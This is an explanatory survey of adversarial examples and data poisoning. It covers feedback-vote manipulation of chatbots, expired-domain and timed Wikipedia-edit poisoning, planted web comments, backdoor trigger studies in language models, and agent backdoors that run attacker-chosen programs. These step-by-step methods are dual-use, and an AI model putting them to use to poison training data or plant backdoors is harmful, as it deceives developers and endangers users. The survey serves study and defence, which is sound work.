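Their main experiment trained a new model on pictures that look mislabelled. For example, the researchers might alter a photograph of a dog slightly so that an existing model classifies it as a cat, then label it "cat", even though a person would still clearly see a dog. A model trained only on such pictures nevertheless classified ordinary, unaltered photographs well. The small changes must have carried real information about cats, since the visible content pointed to the wrong answer or to no answer. In a second experiment, the researchers built a dataset that kept only the robust patterns, and ordinary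 training on it produced a model with some resistance to attack.

This explains transfer, because different models trained for the same task can learn the same fragile patterns. It also means that minimising average error encourages the weakness, because a fragile pattern that predicts the label reduces error on data that no attacker has altered. Training will therefore use the pattern unless something in the procedure discourages it.

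Other papers question how much of the problem this explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these patterns were as useful as ordinary ones, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations of images from them alone. It applies this stricter test and concludes that they are less useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples use no such patterns and instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the fragile patterns are small parts of visible features, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, a designer who filtered them out would also lose some of what a person would recognise.

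A newer explanation is that a network classifies a very wide range of images as, for example, a cat. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed a given class. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an undefended network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was 10 to 20, depending on the measure. If the images classified as cats extend in almost every direction, a photograph of a dog is never far from one of them, so a small change can flip the answer.

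In a comparison of 18 networks, those with smaller regions resisted attacks better, as the explanation predicts, but this is a correlation. The samples also began as random noise, which varies in every direction, so the figure of 3,060 may partly reflect how easy it is to push noise into any class. More broadly, the study concludes that even the most resistant networks accept vastly more images as cats than people do.

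These explanations are mostly compatible. A fragile pattern may be spread thinly over thousands of pixels, with the model's near-linear components adding up the small contributions from each. If the model was trained on too little data, it may also be unable to distinguish that pattern from chance.

### Training on the attack

The most widely studied defence, adversarial training, puts the attacker into the training objective. It still minimises an average, but replaces each example's loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

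minimise over θ: the average, over all examples, of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ), taken over every allowed change δ ]

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats attack and defence as two halves of this formula. The attacker solves the inner maximisation for a fixed model, while the defender chooses the weights θ to make that maximum as small as possible on average. In a typical version for CIFAR-10, training goes as follows:

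1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and add a small random change to each.
2. Compute the gradient and move every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the loss.
3. If any value is now more than 8/255 from the original, pull it back to that limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the pictures have gone through ten rounds.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the model's error on the altered pictures, using their original labels.
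6. Go on to the next batch and design new changes, since the model has changed.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training step with a ten-round attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The ten rounds find a strong attack but not necessarily the strongest, so the training doesn't guarantee that the model will resist every attack.

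In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-step attack during training and reduced their network's error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Training with random noise instead left the error on altered digits at 86% to 90%, about what one would expect from the linear arithmetic.

Models that classify photographs proved harder to defend than those that classify digits. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard because researchers often overestimated how robust their own defences were. The leaderboard tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, most of which use the model's weights. In the main CIFAR-10 ranking, any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, who can change every colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. Robust accuracy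 is the share of test pictures the model classifies correctly after all the attacks.

The figures below come from the RobustBench leaderboard as it stood on 2 April 2026.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, ranked first | 93.68% | 73.71% |

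*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a June 2026 preprint, still puts Bartoldson and colleagues first. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten, the best model in RobustBench's ranking of 3 April 2026 reached only 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% accuracy on ordinary pictures.

The leading CIFAR-10 model in the table is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the undefended one, but it is also much larger and was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. For a fairer comparison, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, looked for undefended models of the same or a similar design to 186 defended models. The defended CIFAR-10 models under this threat model lost an average of 7.6 points of ordinary accuracy. The average loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a large collection of more detailed photographs, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For about half of the defended models,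 Bunzel had to use the known accuracy of a related design, which makes some of the averages less certain. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss was 14 points.

The best undefended CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison makes one error in 200 ordinary pictures, while the leading defended model makes about 13. A company that rarely faces attacks might reasonably choose the undefended model. The defence also works only against the kinds of changes used in training. Road-sign stickers change a few areas by much more than the 8/255 limit, so a high place on this leaderboard is little evidence that a model can resist them.

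### Would earlier care have removed the weakness?

The undefended model's 0% robust accuracy is good evidence that designers neglected security. Ordinary training does not require a model to resist attack, and adding that requirement raised robust accuracy to 44%, then to almost 74%. The idea did not depend on deep learning. Dalvi and colleagues had already built a spam filter that accounted for a spammer's best response in 2004, and someone could have tried the same with images.

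But neglect is a poor explanation for the remaining 26%. Researchers have worked on this problem openly since 2013, with a clear threat model and a public score. Some of their defences still failed almost completely, including two from major conferences in 2019 and 2020 that have robust accuracies of 0.28% and 0.26% on the leaderboard. The designers of these defences were thinking about security, but that was not enough to make their models secure.

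The best results also depend on resources that early designers did not have. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as in the original CIFAR-10 training set, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced AI chips. They expect robust accuracy to level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power.

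Part of that ceiling comes from the test. In a small study, people also got only about 90% of the altered pictures right, because some of the changes had made the original label wrong. If a blurred horse no longer looks like a horse, a model that labels it as something else has not had a security failure. The real gap between the best model and people is therefore probably about 16 percentage points, for very small pictures in ten classes.

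How much designers could have prevented by considering security earlier also depends on which explanation is right. If near-linear components are the main cause, designers chose them because the alternatives were hard to train, and the much older logistic regression has the same weakness. If the cause is a shortage of data, more attention to security would have helped only if it had led to much larger datasets. And if models rely on fragile patterns that do predict the answer, designers could have discouraged their use, but the models would then have made more errors on inputs no one had tampered with. I find this last explanation the hardest to reconcile with simple neglect, because the weakness would come partly from doing well on the task that designers had set.

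## How do outsiders get false data into a training set?

To poison a model, an attacker first has to get something into its training data, but most research skips that step. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of attacks on the later stages of training most often assume that the attacker can add samples. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar criticism of hundreds of earlier papers and asks whether an outsider could really add data.

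Outsiders can often get false data into a training set because developers retrain models on what users supply, pay strangers to label examples, and collect web pages without ensuring that their contents stay the same.

### Retraining on what users supply

Chatbot users supply training data, as borrowers do when a lender retrains on repaid loans. Users vote answers up or down, and the provider periodically adjusts the model to make the kinds of answers users approved more likely. This process is called preference tuning.

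*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) explains why training on user feedback looked safe. Thousands of honest votes should outweigh one dishonest user's. Researchers also thought that preference tuning mostly changed a model's tone and style and left its factual knowledge alone. Users can only rate what the model wrote, so they can't put their own text into the training set.

A user can get round that restriction by telling the model what to write. In the main example, the attacker wants the model to believe in an invented animal called a wag:

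1. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin. On heads it should say that the wag is an African jungle animal, and on tails that no such species exists. The prompt ends with the question "What is a wag?"
2. The model gives the false answer roughly half the time.
3. The attacker votes the false answers up and the true ones down.
4. The provider adds these votes to everyone else's and retrains the model.

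The coin matters because votes can only strengthen an answer the model sometimes gives. If the model never gave the false answer, there would be nothing to vote up, and if it always did, training would have little left to change. The closing question links the false answer to the words an ordinary user would type.

Hillel and colleagues simulated this on Zephyr-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, using 2,000 feedback records, 10% of them from the attacker. When the retrained model had to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, it picked the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a provider who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

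Honest votes didn't weaken the attack much either. In a test with false financial headlines, a model trained on 100 poisoned records among 10,000 honest ones still chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before.

The attack was far weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the usual amounts of poisoned data, its answers reverted to what it had learned before, and even when half of 10,000 records were poisoned, it repeated the falsehood in only 16% of answers. It was easier to make the model write insecure code. After the standard attack, it switched off a security check in 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favor a behavior it has already learned than to teach it a new fact. They had no access to a commercial provider's safeguards, so the experiment shows that the method is vulnerable, but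 nobody outside those companies can say how vulnerable their services are in practice.

Programming assistants collect feedback too. *FDI* (2024) points out that malicious users can easily alter it, and that earlier studies of poisoned code models considered only attackers who planted bad code in public repositories.

### Paying for labels

Many models learn from labels that people write. A company building a filter for abusive pictures may employ people to sort thousands of images, and the model is trained as if their answers were correct. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* gives the example of a labeller on such a project who marks some images wrongly, which changes the kinds of abuse that the model can recognise. The attacker can do this without choosing the pictures.

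The buyer can have several people label each image and compare their answers, at several times the price. This catches a single careless or dishonest labeller but is less effective against a group that agrees on its answers in advance. A deliberate mistake also looks the same as an honest one, so it is hard to know how often labellers cheat.

Language-model developers also pay people to rate answers, and they use those ratings in the same kind of tuning as users' votes. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) includes replies from a 13-billion-parameter model tuned on ratings of which 5% were poisoned. When asked for an identification card with false details, in a prompt containing the backdoor's trigger, the model offered to make one. One hired rater among hundreds would struggle to supply 5% of the ratings, but a subcontractor who recruits the raters might be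 able to.

### Publishing a dataset as a list of links

Nobody checks each example in the largest datasets by hand. Carlini and colleagues say that developers accepted this partly because neural networks work well despite random errors in their training data. Kearns and Li had warned decades earlier that an algorithm that tolerates random errors may not tolerate malicious ones.

LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures for training image models. Its maintainers published only the captions and the web address of each picture, which saves them from storing enormous files and avoids some privacy and copyright problems. But everyone who uses the dataset has to download the pictures again, perhaps years later, and gets whatever the addresses return that day, which may no longer be the pictures that the captions were published with.

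Images on the web change constantly. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M in August 2022, nine months after its release, about 183 million images differed from the originals. The changes they examined seemed harmless, but a malicious replacement would be hard to spot among so many.

An attacker can replace a website's pictures without breaking into the site. Owners rent domain names and sometimes stop paying, and anyone can then take over the name and serve new files from the old addresses. The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets four times, from two data centres in both May and August 2022, and treated a domain as expired if every lookup failed. They then checked which of the expired names were for sale. The figures below come from their updated results.

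| Dataset | Released | Pictures (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Full downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
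| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, by spending no more than $60 a year on expired domains. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for $1,000 on the day it was released.

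An attacker who controls old links can poison a dataset only if people still download it. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only if one internet address asked for at least 90% of the dataset's files on those domains and those files made up at least half of its requests there. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no pictures, only the standard "not found" error.

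The attacker still can't edit the captions, so Carlini and colleagues used ones that already fit the label they wanted. To make a model label an unrelated picture as an apple, they found 1,000 purchasable links with captions that mentioned apples and, in their own copy of the dataset, replaced the image at every link with that picture. They did this for ten target labels at once, and a model trained on the result gave the chosen wrong label in 60% of cases. A similar attack, meant to make a safety filter reject harmless pictures as obscene, worked on 90% of its targets.

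The lists generally lacked file fingerprints that would have exposed a swap, or had ones that downloading tools ignored. One reviewer complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that they were missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs that anyone had used the attack and found none, which may partly explain why nobody had bothered to prevent it.

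### Timing an edit to a snapshot

Some datasets have fixed contents. Wikipedia, for example, forbids automated copying of its live pages and instead publishes complete copies, called snapshots, which developers train on. Anyone can insert a falsehood into an article, but volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time is unlikely to appear in a snapshot.

The attacker can do better by working out when that moment comes. Wikipedia copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, going through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and published live progress reports. So for any article,

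expected copying time ≈ start of this run + (copying time in the last run − start of the last run)

If the last snapshot run reached an article seven hours after starting, the next run will reach it after about seven hours too. Most predictions made this way were within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the true time. An attacker would make the false edit shortly before the predicted time. Even if a volunteer removes it from the live article an hour later, it stays in the snapshot permanently.

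The edit can fail by coming too late, after the article has been copied, or so early that a volunteer removes it first. Carlini and colleagues combined the two risks as

share of edits that get in = average over all articles of [chance that the edit survives until copying] × [1 if the edit comes before copying, otherwise 0]

The researchers estimated how quickly volunteers reverse edits by using 18 months of public edit records, and made no edits themselves. About 32% of the reversals they identified took more than an hour. With the best lead time, and cautious assumptions about when each article was copied, 6.5% of the edits would have been included in the copy.

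The 6.5% figure is better read as the rough chance that one well-timed edit succeeds, and a patient attacker can try the same article again next month. An attacker couldn't rewrite 6.5% of Wikipedia at once, because moderators would block an account that made hundreds of thousands of bad edits in a day, and the researchers chose the lead time with hindsight. Smaller editions were often easier targets because copying them takes less time and is more predictable. Among 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of them were easier to poison than English.

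### Commenting on other people's pages

Wikipedia is a small part of a modern language model's training data. It makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection of training text, and nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues asked in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* whether an attacker could put false data on those pages by posting comments. The attacker wouldn't need to buy anything, control a website or know which pages a developer will use.

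A comment ends up in the training set only if it gets through several stages, so they multiplied the chances:

chance of inclusion = chance that the page has comments × chance that text extraction keeps the comment × chance that the filters keep the page

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The researchers got the 3.4% by searching 181,857 archived pages for signs of comment software. For the later stages, they replaced the existing comments in stored pages with planted ones, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the tools that built Dolma 3. Extraction, which strips menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. General rules on things like length and repetition then kept 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left. These last three steps together give the 5.5%.

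An earlier experiment had found that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model. To get 250 through, the attacker would have to try

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who looked for comment sections first would need only about 6,300 pages. But in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) accepted posts without an account. If those pages pass the filters at the same rate as others, an attacker with no accounts who picked pages at random would need to try about 820,000. Spam protection would increase the number of attempts needed in every case, but the researchers couldn't measure it from stored pages. They did confirm that automated posting works on their own private copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with its default settings.

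Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison slightly overstates the attack's potential, since an attacker would have to comment on every page in the archive that accepts comments to reach 0.13%.

Buying advertisements doesn't work as a way to get text into a training set, even though anyone can pay a network to display their words on thousands of sites. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, which a visitor's browser fills in after the page loads, and Common Crawl saves the page before that happens. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that behaves like a browser, but most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames whose contents the crawler couldn't read as part of the page. The little text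 that did turn up was automatic link suggestions and stray code. Nobody seems to have designed this as a defence against poisoning, since advertising networks isolate their material for other reasons.

### What the filters look for

The filters passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with ordinary ones, so they would have removed most of the pages anyway. They judge a whole page, so a false sentence is more likely to pass if it sits under a decent article. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, telling it which ones had passed. The rewritten comments didn't pass significantly more often, which makes sense if the rest of the page largely decides the result.

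Even entirely false text can pass the filters used on training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the output of Poison Fountain, a service that produces faulty text and code for website owners to feed to AI companies' crawlers. Human checkers found that 66.5% of a sample of its code had broken logic, misused functions or similar defects. Yet 93.6% of the code passed the filters used for a well-known code dataset, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. Another kind of tool traps crawlers in an endless maze of links between nonsense pages. Adding a full stop to each paragraph of these pages raised their pass rate from 16.4% to 91.9%. These filters check whether something looks like normal writing or code, but cannot check whether it is true.

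Zhang and colleagues also found 564 documents from such tools already in Common Crawl, so crawlers do pick up this material outside simulations, though the number is tiny for an archive of that size.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of poison. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed nearly all random characters and kept only 6.7% of the trigger strings that a backdoor would need. But plain claims that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3% of documents. So rewriting would hinder someone planting a backdoor more than someone spreading ordinary propaganda.

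### How much survives later training

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, then put it through a shorter stage of instruction tuning, which teaches it to answer requests. To test whether opinions planted in pretraining last through tuning, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then tuned them on clean data. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement praising the attacker's favourite than to the same statement with the names swapped.

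The table shows the increase over an unpoisoned model of the same size when planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data.

| Model size (parameters) | Increase after pretraining | Increase after instruction tuning | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
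| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Pretraining moved all five models by about the same amount, but the larger ones lost more of the planted preference afterwards. The scores come from only 20 test examples for each pair of rivals, so the difference between the last two rows may be due to chance. Even the largest model is very small by current standards. If the trend continues, instruction tuning might erase nearly all of this kind of poison from a commercial model, but nobody can tell from models this small.

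The doses were also large compared with what comments could deliver. The lowest was 0.001% of the pretraining text, or about 520,000 tokens (word fragments) for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. A planted comment averages about 50 tokens, so the attacker would need some 10,000 comments to survive. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, the attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages. After instruction tuning, this dose left the model 2.3 points more favourable to the attacker's choice.

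## How much false data does it take to change a model?

The simplest predictive model is an average. Suppose a clinic has 100 honest records of patients who each needed 5 mg of a drug, and it predicts that the next patient will need the mean of the recorded doses. An attacker adds eight false records of 20 mg, and the prediction becomes

(100 × 5 mg + 8 × 20 mg) / 108 ≈ 6.1 mg

If the clinic used the median instead (the middle value when the records are sorted), the prediction would stay at 5 mg.

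### How the error measure sets an attacker's influence

The mean is the prediction m that makes the total squared error as small as possible. The median does the same for the total absolute error:

mean: minimise (x₁ − m)² + (x₂ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²

median: minimise |x₁ − m| + |x₂ − m| + … + |xₙ − m|

Under squared error, a record's influence on the prediction is proportional to its distance from the prediction, so a record 15 mg away has 15 times the influence of one 1 mg away. Under absolute error, all records have equal influence, so a false dose of 20 mg has no more effect than a false dose of 6 mg.

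An attacker who can enter any number needs only one false record to control a mean. An entry of 510 mg would double the clinic's prediction to 10 mg. Moving the median takes 100 false records, one for each honest record. Real patients need different doses, so the median of their records would start to move sooner. Eight high records would shift it four places up the sorted list, but this usually changes the predicted dose little because doses near the middle tend to be close together.

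Statisticians were working on this problem decades before anyone attacked a spam filter. Peter Huber published a paper on robust estimation in 1964, and the method now named after him squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. Squared error still remained a standard choice for models that predict numbers, because it is easy to minimise and gives more accurate estimates from untampered data when the errors follow a bell curve.

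### Drug doses, loans and house prices

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, attacked linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted features. Their attacker looks for the false records that

maximise: the model's error on honest records, subject to: the model has the lowest possible training error on the honest and false records together

The attack starts with some false records, then repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that increases the model's error and retrains the model. The strongest versions adjust the outcomes as well as the features. Every value has to stay within the normal range of the data, which rules out anything like the 510 mg entry.

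The researchers tested the attack on three datasets, which covered patients taking warfarin (a drug that prevents blood clots), house sales, and Lending Club loans. For the loans, the model predicted the interest rate. The researchers took 1,400 records from each dataset and used a third for training.

Huawei's white paper says that 8% false data changed the warfarin dose by 75% for half of the patients, and the study supports this with a figure of 75.06%. The training set had about 467 honest records (a third of 1,400), so an attacker would need only about 40 false ones to make up 8% of the total. When false records made up 20%, one version of the model changed the dose by 139% for half of the patients and by 359% for a tenth of them. Jagielski and colleagues sometimes call these figures averages, but their table lists quantiles, so 139% is the smallest change in the more affected half.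 The same is probably true of the 75%.

The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, so a 75% change would be a difference of 22.5 mg. The altered doses were predictions for patients in an old dataset. No one took them, and a doctor might well have questioned them.

The attack damaged predictions of house prices far more than predictions of loan interest rates. All outcomes were scaled from 0 to 1, and the square root of the mean squared error roughly measures a typical mistake on that scale. With 12% false data, one model's typical mistake on house prices was about 0.61, or 61% of the price range. On loans it was about 0.19, even with 20% false data. The loan model was already inaccurate because interest rates did not follow a straight-line pattern, and the researchers suggest that this is why the false records did less additional damage.

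The attackers in these tests knew the training data. Jagielski and colleagues also designed false records using a substitute dataset and added them to the real one. In nine of 12 comparisons, the resulting error was within 12% of the error caused by attackers who knew the real data. Keeping the training records secret therefore gave little protection if the attacker could find similar ones.

The study also tested several defences, including Huber's method. The table compares the squared error on house prices with that of a model trained only on honest data.

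| Defence | How it works | Error, as a multiple of the clean model's |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 60 |
| Huber regression | Limits the pull of distant records | 198 |
| RONI | Rejects records that make a trial model less accurate | 71 |
| RANSAC | Fits random samples and rejects a fit with too many outliers | 4.7 |
| TRIM | Repeatedly refits the model to the records it predicts best | Within 1% of the clean model's |

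Huber regression made matters worse here, even though the median, which relies on the same idea, worked well in the clinic. Statisticians designed such methods for faulty records that look clearly different from the rest. Jagielski and colleagues' attack produces false records that resemble genuine ones, which can be done in many ways when a model has hundreds of features. A designer in the 1990s who had used robust statistics would have stopped crude attacks but probably not this one.

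TRIM, which the researchers designed with an attacker in mind, did much better. It fits a model to a random selection of the records, then picks the records in the full set that this model predicts best and fits a new model to those. It repeats this until the result stops changing. TRIM needs an estimate of how many records are genuine, but there is a mathematical limit on the damage an attacker can do.

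### Why a backdoor needs so little

In the clinic, the false records compete with 100 genuine ones that point to a different dose. A backdoor avoids most of this competition. *BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, is one of the best-known early studies of backdoors. To plant one in a road-sign classifier, an attacker could copy some photographs of stop signs, add a small yellow square to each copy and label the copies as speed limits. The classifier would still learn to recognise ordinary stop signs from the unaltered photographs, but it would also learn that a yellow square means a speed limit, because no genuine photograph pairs the square with a different label.

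The same trick works on the clinic's records. Suppose each record also contains a clinic code, and the attacker gives the eight false records a code that no real clinic uses. The model now predicts

dose = a + b × t, where t is 1 if the record has the false code and 0 if it does not

The best fit is a = 5 and b = 15. The model correctly predicts 5 mg for ordinary patients, but it predicts 20 mg for anyone whose record has the code. Adding a million honest records changes neither number, because t is 0 in all of them, so they provide no information about b. Minimising absolute error doesn't help either, since the median dose in the eight coded records is also 20 mg.

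In this small model, a single false record would be enough. A neural network learns in many small steps, so it needs more repetition. Still, the example suggests that a backdoor may depend more on the number of false records than on their share of the data.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Earlier experiments on language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Under that assumption, an attacker would need more documents to poison a larger model, because developers train larger models on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

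The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions. Each document began like an ordinary one, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. They wanted the model to write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger. To test this, they measured perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, because the text was then noticeably garbled.

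The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The table shows how small a share of the training text 250 documents were when each model had the standard amount, about 20 tokens per parameter. The shares for the two middle sizes are calculated from the average length of the poisoned documents.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
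|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If poisoning a model took a fixed share of its training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would need about 5,400 for the largest. Souly and colleagues think larger models may make up for the extra honest text by learning more from each example. This part of the problem would be hard to blame on neglect, because developers want that ability. It makes a model more useful by letting it learn an obscure fact from a few web pages, but it also lets the model learn a planted rule from a few pages.

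In smaller experiments, the researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. However, when they put many poisoned examples into the same training step, the attack needed more of them. They tentatively suggest that the model has to go through a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text.

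Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the dataset had 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

These results cover only simple behaviours. Writing gibberish is a nuisance that a user would notice at once. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Their largest model was also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

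Combining the figure of 250 poisoned documents with estimates of how outsiders get text into a training set also requires care, because the texts differ in length. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments that Graf and colleagues planted on web pages averaged about 50. An attacker who got 250 such comments into a corpus would contribute about 3% as much text as Souly and colleagues did.

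### False medical claims

An attacker who wants to spread a falsehood to everyone can't rely on a trigger, so the false text has to compete with honest text, mainly on the same subject. If honest writing about vaccines made up 0.01% of a corpus, adding false articles equal to 0.001% of the corpus would make about one-eleventh of its vaccine text false.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of replacing a small part of The Pile, a widely used collection of training text that includes medical papers, with misinformation written by a language model. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they produced 150,000 articles in 24 hours. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation took only 2,000 articles and increased the amount of harmful content in the trained model's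 output by 4.8%.

That is a modest effect, and the poisoned models were far from repeating the false claim every time. But standard tests did not detect it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the risks of using language models in medicine, reports that the poisoned models' scores on ordinary benchmarks did not change.

A medical benchmark typically covers many subjects and averages the results into one score. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 questions are about vaccines, and poisoning makes the model get two more of them wrong. The score falls by 0.2 percentage points, which a developer would reasonably attribute to chance. Benchmarks are also often multiple choice, so they may not show what the model would write if a patient asked for advice. Alber and colleagues found the damage because they used prompts designed to bring out harmful answers. A hospital that didn't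 know which subject an attacker had chosen would have to test every subject this way.

The team also checked the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. This method does not require finding the false articles in the training data. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, but about 19% of the answers it flagged were harmless, so a clinic that used it would still need someone to review the flagged answers.

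### Backdoors that reach an agent's actions

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files or run commands on a computer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) showed that an outsider's text could plant a backdoor that affects what an agent does. When the trigger appeared, the agent issued a command to download and run a program the attacker had chosen. The attacker could later change that program without altering the model.

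The researchers trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data in the usual later stages of training to teach the models to follow instructions, prefer safe answers and complete tasks on a command line. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a kind of file path that could appear naturally in a user's request.

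| Model size (parameters) | Success with an ordinary file path | Success with a planted rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures give the agent 32 attempts at each request and count a success if it issues the malicious command at least once. If every request had the same chance p of success on a single attempt, the 92.7% would mean

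1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927, so p ≈ 0.08

The chance of success probably varies between requests, so the average for a single attempt is probably higher than 8%. Hu and colleagues defend the 32 attempts by arguing that an agent in real use may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for an attack on a large company, but the 32-attempt figure exaggerates the danger of any single request.

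Clean training did not remove the backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after the model learned to follow instructions and 92.7% at the end of training. By contrast, Graf and colleagues had found that planted opinions about companies mostly faded during later training, especially in larger models. The difference may come from the trigger, because later training can easily change a general preference but has little effect on a response to something that never appears in the clean data.

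The dose was much larger than in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The smallest dose Hu and colleagues tried was 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, so 0.1% corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command at least once for only 1.4% of requests. Larger doses gave uneven results, with a rate of 0.8% at a dose of 0.01% but 20.0% at 0.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the 20.0% is nearly twice the three-run average in the table, so chance plays a large part. Still, planting a harmful action seems to take far more text than planting gibberish.

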